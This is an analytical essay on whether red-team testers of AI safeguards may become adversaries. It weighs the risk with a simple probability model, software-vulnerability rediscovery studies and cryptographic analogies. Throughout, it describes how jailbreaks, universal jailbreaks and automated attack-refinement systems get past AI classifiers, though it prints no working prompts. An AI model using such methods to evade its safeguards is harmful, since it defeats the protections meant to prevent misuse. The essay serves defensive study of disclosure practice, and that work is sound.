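# Testing AI safeguards when the tester may become an adversary

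## Who tests AI safeguards, and what testers are shown

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing an AI system, for instance to break into computers or make a chemical weapon. Developers test safeguards by giving people permission to attack them. These testers may be the developer's own staff, a hired firm, members of the public seeking a reward, or government officials. When a tester gets past a safeguard, both the tester and the developer learn where it is weak. The tester still knows what they learned even after the developer repairs the safeguard. This retained knowledge may be useful to an adversary, meaning anyone who would gain from defeating the safeguard now or later. The tester might become an adversary, work for one, or tell one what they know. The same problem existed before AI, for states that inspect each other's weapons sites and for companies that invite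 hackers to attack their software.

In a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took six hours to find a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Nothing suggests that any of the researchers misused the method, but it may still have worked after the updates, and OpenAI could not take back their knowledge of it.

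### What a safeguard consists of

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of defence for Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look harmful, and it analyses past use for patterns of misuse. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for that kind of analysis, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company expects each layer to fail sometimes and relies on the combination.

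Anthropic sets its classifiers to block harmful requests and also many that are probably benign. This safety margin annoys users, but it means that many jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards, only unlock requests within the margin and yield nothing dangerous. Others unlock one specific harmful behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. A tester who keeps a minor jailbreak gains very little, but a universal one is worth stealing or buying for as long as it works.

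### Red-teaming, and why developers let outsiders do it

Attacking a safeguard with permission is usually called red-teaming, or adversarial testing. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to American military war games, in which blue teams fought enemy red teams. People in computer security adopted the term for exercises in which skilled hackers imitate an attacker and try to break into a particular network. The meaning is looser in AI. Testers are typically told what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, using different strategies, to try to make it do those things. Some people also use the term for tests that only measure what a model can do, which don't necessarily show anyone how to defeat a safeguard.

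Testers are not all shown the same things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggests giving them a model with realistic safeguards in place, the developer's rules on acceptable content, and documentation of known vulnerabilities. The documentation is meant to keep testers from wasting effort finding those vulnerabilities again, but it also means a tester can start with a list of weaknesses that other people found.

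In practice, developers decide who tests their safeguards and what testers are shown, and outsiders have seen fairly little. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, identified only a few kinds of access that outsiders had been given beyond ordinary use of the model: some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, a single staff interview, private assurances from companies, and "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse. It predicts that outside assessors will need much more. Helpful-only versions are the most sensitive item on that list, and governments do get something similar. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results for OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

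A developer could avoid most of the risk by testing only with its own staff. But a company picks red-team scenarios and testers to fit its predictions of how its model might do harm, so, as CSET points out, whatever it fails to imagine goes untested. Outsiders bring methods the developer did not choose and, in some fields, knowledge it does not have. The Frontier Model Forum mentions highly specialised and classified subjects, where a private company may lack both the data and the expertise.

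Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies also have a reason to play down successful jailbreaks, because they like to boast of models that withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so the paper is not a neutral source on the value of outside testing.

FAR.AI's own results still support them. In July 2026 it attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whatever tests the makers of those two models had run, they had left vulnerabilities that were very cheap to exploit. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

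Five days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two findings are compatible, since FAR.AI's result covers only the attacks FAR.AI ran. They also illustrate a limit CSET stresses, that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but not that there are none. So developers keep bringing in new testers. Anthropic says the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak before launch. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank four outside groups for helping to test versions of a single classifier system: the bounty platform HackerOne, FAR.AI, and the British and American government institutes. Each extra team makes it more likely that the developer hears of a flaw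 before a criminal does, but also adds to the number of people who know how the safeguard fails.

Automated search might reduce this risk, because running a program that looks for jailbreaks on the developer's own machines reveals nothing to people outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of such search. But OpenAI also used human experts and external testers, which suggests it did not think automated search was enough.

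Jailbreaks are getting harder to find. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although the UK institute, where Davies works, could still break every model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good for safety, but if only a few skilled people can find a working jailbreak, each one is probably worth more to an adversary, and it matters more who those people are.

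### Terms from arms control and software security

In arms control, a verification system is the set of inspections, instruments and records that one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. The host is the party whose site or equipment is inspected, and the inspector checks it for the other side. An inspector often works for the host's rival. The host knows this beforehand and can plan the visit on the assumption that everything the inspector sees will reach the rival government.

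The developer whose model is under test usually starts by assuming that the tester is on its side. The Frontier Model Forum asks outside assessors for strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and controls on who can open the files. These precautions guard against a careless partner but would do much less to stop one who meant harm.

In software security, a flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or piece of code that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change that removes it. Once a computer's owner installs the patch, the exploit no longer works on that computer.

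A jailbreak is roughly equivalent to a software exploit, but AI models have no exact equivalent of a patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. One is the adversarial example, an input altered to fool an image classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. The paper adds that some flaws outside AI can't be patched either, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry deals with Spectre by blocking known exploits and trying to make others harder to carry out.

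Anthropic had a similar result with Fable 5. It trained a new classifier that blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about repairs in general, and say that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This disagreement matters because only a complete repair makes a tester's memory of a jailbreak harmless.

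### Who the testers are

Hired firms and non-profits test models by arrangement with the developer, and some work for several developers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) raises the possibility that evaluators misuse their access, and that people who review several companies unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A hired firm becomes an adversary when it or a former employee exploits one client's weaknesses for that client's rival.

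Bounty hunters are individuals who look for jailbreaks in return for a reward. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can join. Public contests are open to a wider group of people. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for ways of jailbreaking models from leading companies.

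A bounty hunter could become an adversary by selling a jailbreak to criminals, or by publishing it in anger at a developer who ignored their report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the sale as a risk rather than something that has happened, but they point to existing demand. Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking.

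Competitors examine one another's models too. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly because researchers at Amazon, which also develops models, had found a way past the model's safeguards. A competitor may gain customers when a rival's safeguard fails in public, so it can be an adversary to the developer whose model is tested even if it wishes no one harm.

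The developer's own government wants the safeguard to work, and Anthropic has promised American officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. But the same government employs people whose job is to break into foreign computers. It would become an adversary if it kept a jailbreak for those people to use instead of reporting it to the developer to be fixed.

Inspectors from a rival state are so far hypothetical. They would check compliance with a treaty that limited some kind of AI development or required certain safeguards. Because they would work for an adversary from the start, the treaty would have to be effective even if they reported everything they learned to their government.

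### Turned, robbed or obliged

Suppose a testing firm finds a universal jailbreak and reports it to the developer. The tester may later turn against the developer and use or sell the jailbreak, whether for money, out of resentment or because of a new job. Even if the tester stays loyal, a thief may break into the firm's computers and copy the report, perhaps without the tester noticing. Or a law or the firm's parent company may require the tester to pass the finding on. That would not be a betrayal, and the tester may even have told the developer about the duty in advance.

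A tester may turn against the developer, have their report stolen, or be legally required to disclose what they know. People easily group these risks together as a problem of untrustworthy testers, and then choose the wrong precaution. A non-disclosure agreement gives a tester a reason not to turn, but it doesn't deter a thief and may not hold against a law that compels disclosure. Deleting the report once the developer has repaired the safeguard leaves less to steal, but a tester who has turned can work from memory. A background check is meant to find signs that someone might turn, and an honest person can easily pass it even if their government is entitled to ask what they know.

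A tester's good intentions help least against theft, and developers and testers have no settled way of guarding against it. Reviewers need detailed documents about a model's defences, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that such documents could also help an attacker. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both the developer's designs and the independent tester's results. Proposals include secure technical environments and encrypted test set-ups, but the problem remains largely unexplored.

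Obligations are harder to judge because some of them are useful. Anthropic has committed to notify the US government when it learns of significant jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to let testers share their findings with governments and other affected developers. They say that under current bounty agreements, participants may not disclose anything outside the programme without the company's consent. A participant whose own country required a report would have to break either the contract or the law.

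Whether a duty to report does any harm depends on who receives the report and what they do with it. The host can ask about such duties before it grants access, but it can't find out then whether a tester will later develop a grudge or be burgled. The dangers can also combine, as when an inspector from a rival state has to report home and a third country then steals the report from that state's files.

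## What testers take away and how long it stays useful

Testers can take away several kinds of knowledge. They may know of a specific flaw, such as a request the model answered when it should have refused. They may have a method for finding a whole class of flaws, which they can use again after the developer has blocked the first few. They may also know the safeguard's design, including its thresholds (the scores at which a classifier starts to block requests). Most testers also know what nobody tested, because the contract left it out or there was no time.

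A working patch makes knowledge of a specific flaw useless, but it does much less against a method for producing attacks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers built automated systems that improve attacks step by step, and used one to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic can block that jailbreak, but the testers still have the system that produced it. Knowledge of a safeguard's design stays useful until the developer changes the design. A gap in the testing remains until someone tests it, which may take little work if the developer knows about the gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to bounty programmes that run for only a month or two and cover very specific kinds of attack. Everyone who takes part in such a programme learns what it left untested.

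### The case against testers who might become adversaries

Someone who wanted to keep potential adversaries out of testing altogether could argue as follows:

1. Testing gives people knowledge that outsiders lack.
2. That knowledge stays useful after the test.
3. The tester may later have a motive to use it and a route for doing so.
4. The expected loss from such use is greater than the gain from the flaws that the developer fixes.

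If all these claims are true, the developer should turn such people away, however skilled they are. The claims about motive and route depend on the tester and the tester's employer. The other claims depend mostly on the safeguard and on what the developer does with a report, and there is evidence about each.

A tester's access determines whether they learn anything that outsiders don't know. A tester with only an ordinary account can do nothing that a paying customer couldn't. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 took few resources, so almost anyone could have discovered them too.

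Anthropic gave government testers far more access. They received the architecture of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, lists of specific prohibited requests, and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which let them tell whether one failed attempt came closer than another. An ordinary customer learns only that a request failed. Anthropic says this access made the testers better at finding vulnerabilities, and it would presumably do the same for anyone else who had it. So the claim that testing gives people special knowledge is weak for public contests but strong for the kind of access that makes testing most productive.

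### A simple model of the trade

The following arithmetic is an illustration with invented numbers. Take one flaw that a test would find, and let

- q be the chance that attackers find it unaided,
- f be the chance that the developer fixes it once the tester has reported it, and
- a be the chance that the tester uses or leaks it if it stays unfixed.

Suppose also that the loss is the same whoever exploits the flaw, and that nothing leaks before the fix.

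Without a test, the expected loss is q times the cost of an attack. With a test, a loss can occur only if the flaw stays unfixed, which has probability 1 − f. Attackers may then find the flaw by themselves, or they may fail to find it and get it from the tester, which together has probability q + a(1 − q). Testing pays when (1 − f) × (q + a(1 − q)) is smaller than q, and this simplifies to:

f·q > (1 − f)·a·(1 − q)

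The left side is the loss that the repair prevents, and the right side is the loss that the tester adds.

Suppose that attackers have a 30% chance of finding the flaw, the developer fixes 80% of reported flaws, and 5% of testers would misuse an unfixed flaw. The left side is then 0.24 and the right side 0.007, so testing is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose that attackers have only a 5% chance, the developer fixes 10%, and 30% of testers would misuse an unfixed flaw. The left side falls to 0.005 and the right side rises to about 0.26, so the developer would do better not to test.

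Rearranging the formula gives f/(1 − f) multiplied by q/(1 − q) as the highest value of a at which testing still breaks even. In the unfavourable example this is about 0.6%, so the developer would need testers who are almost perfectly reliable. In the favourable example it is more than 100%, so testing is worthwhile even if the tester is certain to leak every flaw left unfixed. The same is true whenever f and q add up to more than one, so a developer that repairs nearly everything in a system that attackers would get into anyway has little reason to worry about its testers' loyalty.

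The model leaves out quite a lot. Most importantly, the tester in the model learns about only one flaw, whereas a real tester can use knowledge of the design to find further flaws that the developer never hears about. Let d be the number of these further flaws per flaw reported, and suppose that nobody else would have found them. The right side of the formula then grows by a × d. With the favourable numbers, testing is still worthwhile as long as d is below about 4.7. That leaves a fair margin, but a tester who knows the full architecture might well exceed it, and d is very hard to estimate.

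The model also assumes that testers report everything they find. A tester who already works for an adversary could report the minor flaws and withhold the most serious one. The developer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, so for that flaw f is zero and giving the tester access has only done harm, unless another tester finds it too.

The harm from a jailbreak also depends on who obtains it. A government might do much more damage with it than the criminals who would otherwise have found it. But a report can help a developer even when no fix is available, because the developer can postpone a release or watch for misuse.

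### How often people found the same flaw before AI

Studies of rediscovery in software security offer some evidence on q. Rediscovery happens when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows about. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016. All of the exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker has not released a fix for. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws other people had since found and made public.

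An exploit in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted how long it would last. If the maker doesn't fix a flaw, a tester who becomes an adversary could probably still exploit it several years later.

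Not everyone accepted these findings. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown of Exodus, a company that supplies such exploits, who put their average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and perhaps unusual. The dataset also shows how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry mostly about adversaries who find a flaw and say nothing.

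In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records instead. They collected more than 2,600 reports of flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, nearly all rated high or critical. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it before it became public. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Only two of OpenSSL's 57 flaws were rediscovered. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

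These figures come from Herr and colleagues' October 2017 revision. In the original, they mistakenly counted some duplicates that Google's own testing software generated, and correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

Much of the gap between the studies is probably due to who was looking for flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws, with different techniques, from people who intend to report what they find. Bounty hunters on Chrome, by contrast, compete for the same rewards. So q depends on the searchers as well as the flaw. It rises when many people search the same place with the same tools, and by 2026 AI had given many people the same tools.

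### What AI has done to rediscovery

In April, Willison (2026) quoted the software developer Willy Tarreau as saying that the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Tarreau said that most of the reports were correct and that duplicates, which had never happened before, now arrived daily. The kernel's maintainers have since added a rule to *Security bugs*, part of the kernel's documentation, telling people who find a bug with AI help to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

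Other projects have seen something similar. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, Bagnall estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, receives more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. This is an impression rather than a count, but it is well above the rates that Herr and colleagues found. A bug-finder in the same discussion disagreed, having reported about a dozen bugs to a major project without hearing of any duplicates.

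A serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, shows how quickly others can find the same flaw. The security firms Calif and Wiz reported it on August 11 and August 24, 2026, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on September 18. Moussouris (2026) adds in *PHP2Shell* that after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, a team at the company Chainguard used a leading AI model to find the same bugs that night.

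This matters for both a and q. A tester once had to hand over the details of a flaw to do any damage, but now an unguarded remark about where to look may be enough. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to October 17, four days before the patches came out. Those attackers may have found it unaided or heard about it from someone, and the dates alone can't show which.

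There is also evidence that different AI systems find fewer of the same flaws than all this suggests. The security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects, using the same instructions and checks. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that they produced 121 distinct potential issues after Echo removed repeats and false alarms. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. An attacker who uses a different model from the tester's may therefore miss what the tester found.

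But this does not really contradict the maintainers. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, blamed the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Echo compared different tools, and only three of them, while thousands of people are now searching the Linux kernel. Even so, more than one model found about 17% of Echo's issues.

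Public records also suggest that people are finding old flaws faster. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, grew by 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where the researchers could date the code, people were reporting serious bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Such flaws would once have lasted longest in a private collection. Lbath and colleagues warn that few records name the tool behind a finding, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an exploit found today will last 6.9 years.

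Testers with access to restricted models may have a head start, but probably a short one. On security benchmarks, models that anyone can download tend to reach the scores of closed models after about eight months, according to Lbath and colleagues. GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%.

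Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, goes further than these figures. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* argues that insight into flaws is no longer scarce because attackers can run the same models as defenders. The hard part now is working out which of the many candidate flaws are real. If so, a tester's special knowledge is worth much less than it was, but it is still worth something. Echo's models made 446 reports to arrive at 121 issues, and an adversary who gets a confirmed flaw from a tester can skip that sorting.

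People who find a flaw often don't exploit it. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) cites a count of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI help in the first half of 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Most people who rediscover a flaw are researchers who report it, so rediscovery rates overstate the losses that a repair prevents.

### How many reported flaws get fixed

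Developers control f more directly than q, and f varies widely in software. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws to the people who maintain the code. Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws when the finders sent a selected set of reports, but only 5% to 26% when they sent reports in bulk. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 AI-generated reports directly to maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the flaws. Although some of the rest are recent and may still be fixed, and the programmes differ in how serious and reliable their reports are, reporting many flaws clearly doesn't ensure that many get fixed.

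Combining these rates with the rediscovery figures gives a rough idea of how far a host needs to trust its testers. The table shows the highest chance of misuse at which testing still breaks even. Its rows use the one-year rate from Ablon and Bogart, the overall rate from Herr and colleagues, and Bagnall's estimate for Samba.

| Chance that others find the flaw | 5% of reports fixed | 25% fixed | 94% fixed |
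|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | 0.3% | 2% | 96% |
| 12.7% | 0.8% | 5% | always pays |
| 33% | 3% | 17% | always pays |

None of these rates measures discovery by attackers, so the cells are only a guide. Still, the values change far more from left to right than from top to bottom. A developer can use testers it hardly trusts if it fixes nearly everything they report, but if it ignores most reports, it is mainly teaching people how to attack it.

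The PHP case shows that a tester's findings can stay useful to an attacker for years. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of the two flaws behind the alarm to an outside security audit in 2024. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix. Its engineers worried that changing the code might break existing software or give attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and work on the fix repeatedly stalled. Anyone who remembered the audit's findings knew about the flaw roughly two years before the researchers who raised the alarm in 2026.

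### Fixing one jailbreak or a whole class

There seem to be no published rediscovery rates for jailbreaks, but a few results give an idea of q. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two leading models by combining simple public techniques. Attackers would surely find some of these on their own.

The model is misleading when it counts the repair of a flaw as a loss prevented, because an attacker who can't use one jailbreak will just use the next. Ablon and Bogart make the same point about software. If flaws are so dense that another one usually exists, reporting one protects people only modestly. Rescorla had already asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) whether finding and fixing flaws one at a time is worth the effort.

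When jailbreaks are this plentiful, it makes little difference whether a tester leaks one or the developer fixes one. Leaks and fixes matter more for models like Claude Fable 5, where testers found no universal jailbreak before launch. If someone did find one, it would be valuable, and attackers might take a long time to find it themselves. When q is this low, the harm a leak could do depends almost entirely on whether the developer can fix the jailbreak.

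Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks at once.

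Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that government testers found in its early classifiers. For one universal jailbreak, though, it decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack. That sort of repair takes longer, but it reduces the value of what testers know far more than a patch does. Someone who remembers a blocked jailbreak can try variations, and one may well work if the developer has blocked only the original wording. Repairing the whole class blocks the variations too, and a new architecture also makes some of the testers' design knowledge out of date.

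A quick repair may still leave the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for instance, blocked one technique but flagged more harmless requests as a result. A developer who tried to block every class of jailbreak this way would end up with a model that refuses a lot of legitimate work. Quick repairs are possible, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say, but Google may also be right that a lasting solution needs long research.

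Software has a similar problem. In 2015 researchers disclosed a set of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. Herr and colleagues note that the patch for the original bug left many related ones unfixed, and other people later found several of them. Repairing a whole class of software flaws is possible, but slow. Memory-safety bugs, a common type of programming error that newer languages largely prevent, fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, according to figures cited by Lbath and colleagues.

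A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can update the safeguard for every user at once, without publishing what it changed. If the update works, the tester's jailbreak stops working everywhere the company serves the model. The company can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Software vulnerabilities are harder to deal with in this respect, because a patch protects only the people who install it, and in large organisations it can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Attackers can meanwhile study the patch to learn what it repairs. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, starting from public patches, wrote working exploits for browsers within hours.

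A company can fix a jailbreak only in its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some universal jailbreaks work on models from several companies. A tester may report such a jailbreak in good faith, see the first company fix it, and still know a way past its competitors' safeguards.

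## Systems built to withstand an enemy who knows how they work

A tester's knowledge of a safeguard would matter much less if the safeguard still worked against people who knew everything about its design. Cryptographers have aimed for this since the nineteenth century, and they now routinely invite strangers to attack their ciphers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not need to be secret, so that it would cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Another was that its users should be able to remember the key and change it at will. A key is a small piece of secret information, nowadays a random number, that a cipher uses to scramble a message and the recipient needs to read it.

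The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, told the security researcher Steven Bellovin that one of the agency's centres assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

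A cipher of this kind still depends on a secret key, but an army can easily replace a leaked key by choosing another. If its security depended on a secret design, a leak would force it to invent a new cipher and re-equip everyone.

A host with such a system could give a tester the full design and a copy to practise on, then use a different key for real messages. The tester would leave knowing only what was already public, so the host would be no worse off if the tester later became an adversary, had the information stolen or had to report to a government.

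But a tester who finds a flaw in the cipher itself, and keeps quiet about it, may be able to read messages under any key. Designers can aim to satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle and still fail. Cryptographers therefore have many people attack a design, so that one person's silence is unlikely to keep a flaw hidden.

### The AES competition

The best-known example is the competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher for sensitive but unclassified government information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the project in January 1997 and required a published design that anyone in the world could use royalty-free. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) describe the selection process in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. NIST accepted 15 designs from companies and universities in twelve countries and asked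 cryptographers everywhere to look for weaknesses. In August 1999 it cut the list to five, and a second, more thorough round of attacks ran until May 2000. That round produced 37 conference papers and 136 sets of public comments, all of which NIST put online. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers.

NIST did not need to know whose side the ciphers' reviewers were on. The finalist teams, which included IBM and RSA Laboratories, had an interest in finding faults in one another's ciphers. Foreign intelligence services could also read everything that was published. The NSA took part openly, and its engineers gave NIST an analysis of how the five finalists performed in hardware.

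The selection team also considered what to do if someone broke the winner. Some commenters wanted a backup standard. The team decided against one, partly because products would still include older approved ciphers. It said that NIST could check whether the other finalists resisted the same attack.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, a public design that could hide a secret

Publishing a design is not enough if one party has chosen part of it for its own reasons. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers from which software makes keys. The NSA had developed and promoted the method. All of it was public, including two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve (a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers), but the standard didn't show how the NSA had chosen the points.

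At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of a number taken from s·Q and computes its next secret from s·P. Someone who knows a number e for which P = e·Q can recover s·Q from the output by trying out the few missing digits, then multiply it by e. Since e·(s·Q) = s·P, this gives them the generator's next secret, and they can predict everything it produces from then on. Calculating e from P and Q is impractically hard.

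Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, citing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and *The New York Times* connected the effort to this generator. NIST then advised people to stop using it and later removed it from the standard. Whoever chose the points could have kept e, but nobody has publicly proved that the NSA did.

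Outsiders found the problem about a year after publication, so open scrutiny worked, but NIST took another six years to warn users. An AI developer could face a similar problem if it let a government agency help set a classifier's thresholds or write its training data. The agency would know about any weaknesses it had planted, and ordinary testing might never reveal them.

### Seals whose designs anyone could study

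Physical security is a less encouraging example than AES. A tamper-indicating seal, such as a strip of tape or a loop of metal cable, is supposed to show whether someone has opened a container. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists uses including shipping, drug tests and tracking hazardous materials.

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 types of seal at Los Alamos, most of them in widespread use, and got past every one without leaving any evidence that the usual inspection would detect. They demonstrated 132 ways of doing this, all with simple tools that one person could carry. A well-practised person working alone took 4.3 minutes on average, with times ranging from three seconds to about two hours. Tools and materials cost $56 on average for a first attempt and much less for a repeat.

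Each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than one second to the time needed to defeat it. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the work to 198 more seals. Johnston's team later moved to Argonne National Laboratory, which reported on 393 attacks and again concluded that expensive high-tech seals were not automatically better.

Anyone could get most of these seals and practise on them, and some of the attacks used information that makers or users would give to anybody. This openness had not made the seals strong. NIST organised a long public attack on 15 ciphers and then rejected all but one, whereas many buyers of seals had probably never seen a serious test of the product. A seal also has no secret key, as even its serial number can be read by an intruder, so someone who learns to defeat one seal can defeat others of the same type wherever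 they are.

Johnston and Garcia thought that small, cheap changes would make most of the seals much harder to defeat. They also thought that guards would detect far more tampering if they knew the most likely attacks and watched for them. Guards can't do this unless someone tells them about the attacks. The researchers published overall results and offered to discuss details with people who had a legitimate interest.

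Johnston, Warner and colleagues later recommended "anti-evidence" seals in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006). These seals hold secret information from the start and erase it when someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to record the tampering and preserve that record until an inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to hide the damage. With an anti-evidence seal, an intruder can know exactly how the seal works and still be unable to put the information back. The information acts much like a cipher key, and the inspector can choose a new one each time.

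### Whether an AI safeguard has a key

A good key is something an attacker needs but can't work out by using the system. It also has too many possible values to guess. The shortest AES key, at 128 bits, has about 3 × 10³⁸. The owner can replace a key without changing anything else.

AI developers keep parts of their safeguards secret, such as classifiers' internal parameters and thresholds and the exact list of prohibited requests. Developers can replace these secrets, but the secrets don't protect the system as a cryptographic key does, because an attacker can find a request that gets through without knowing any of them. Every answer or refusal also reveals a little about which requests the classifier blocks.

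Anthropic has published much of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe a classifier system whose first stage, a probe that takes little compute, reads the internal activity of the model it protects and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. They give the formula for combining the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the first and 0.45 on the second. An enemy can therefore know most of the system, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. But testers still found a serious flaw in it within about 198,000 attempts, a tiny number next to 3 × 10³⁸.

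Safeguards face an even harder test in models that anyone can download, because the enemy has the whole system. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals and switch off any classifiers that came with it. Davies said such models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

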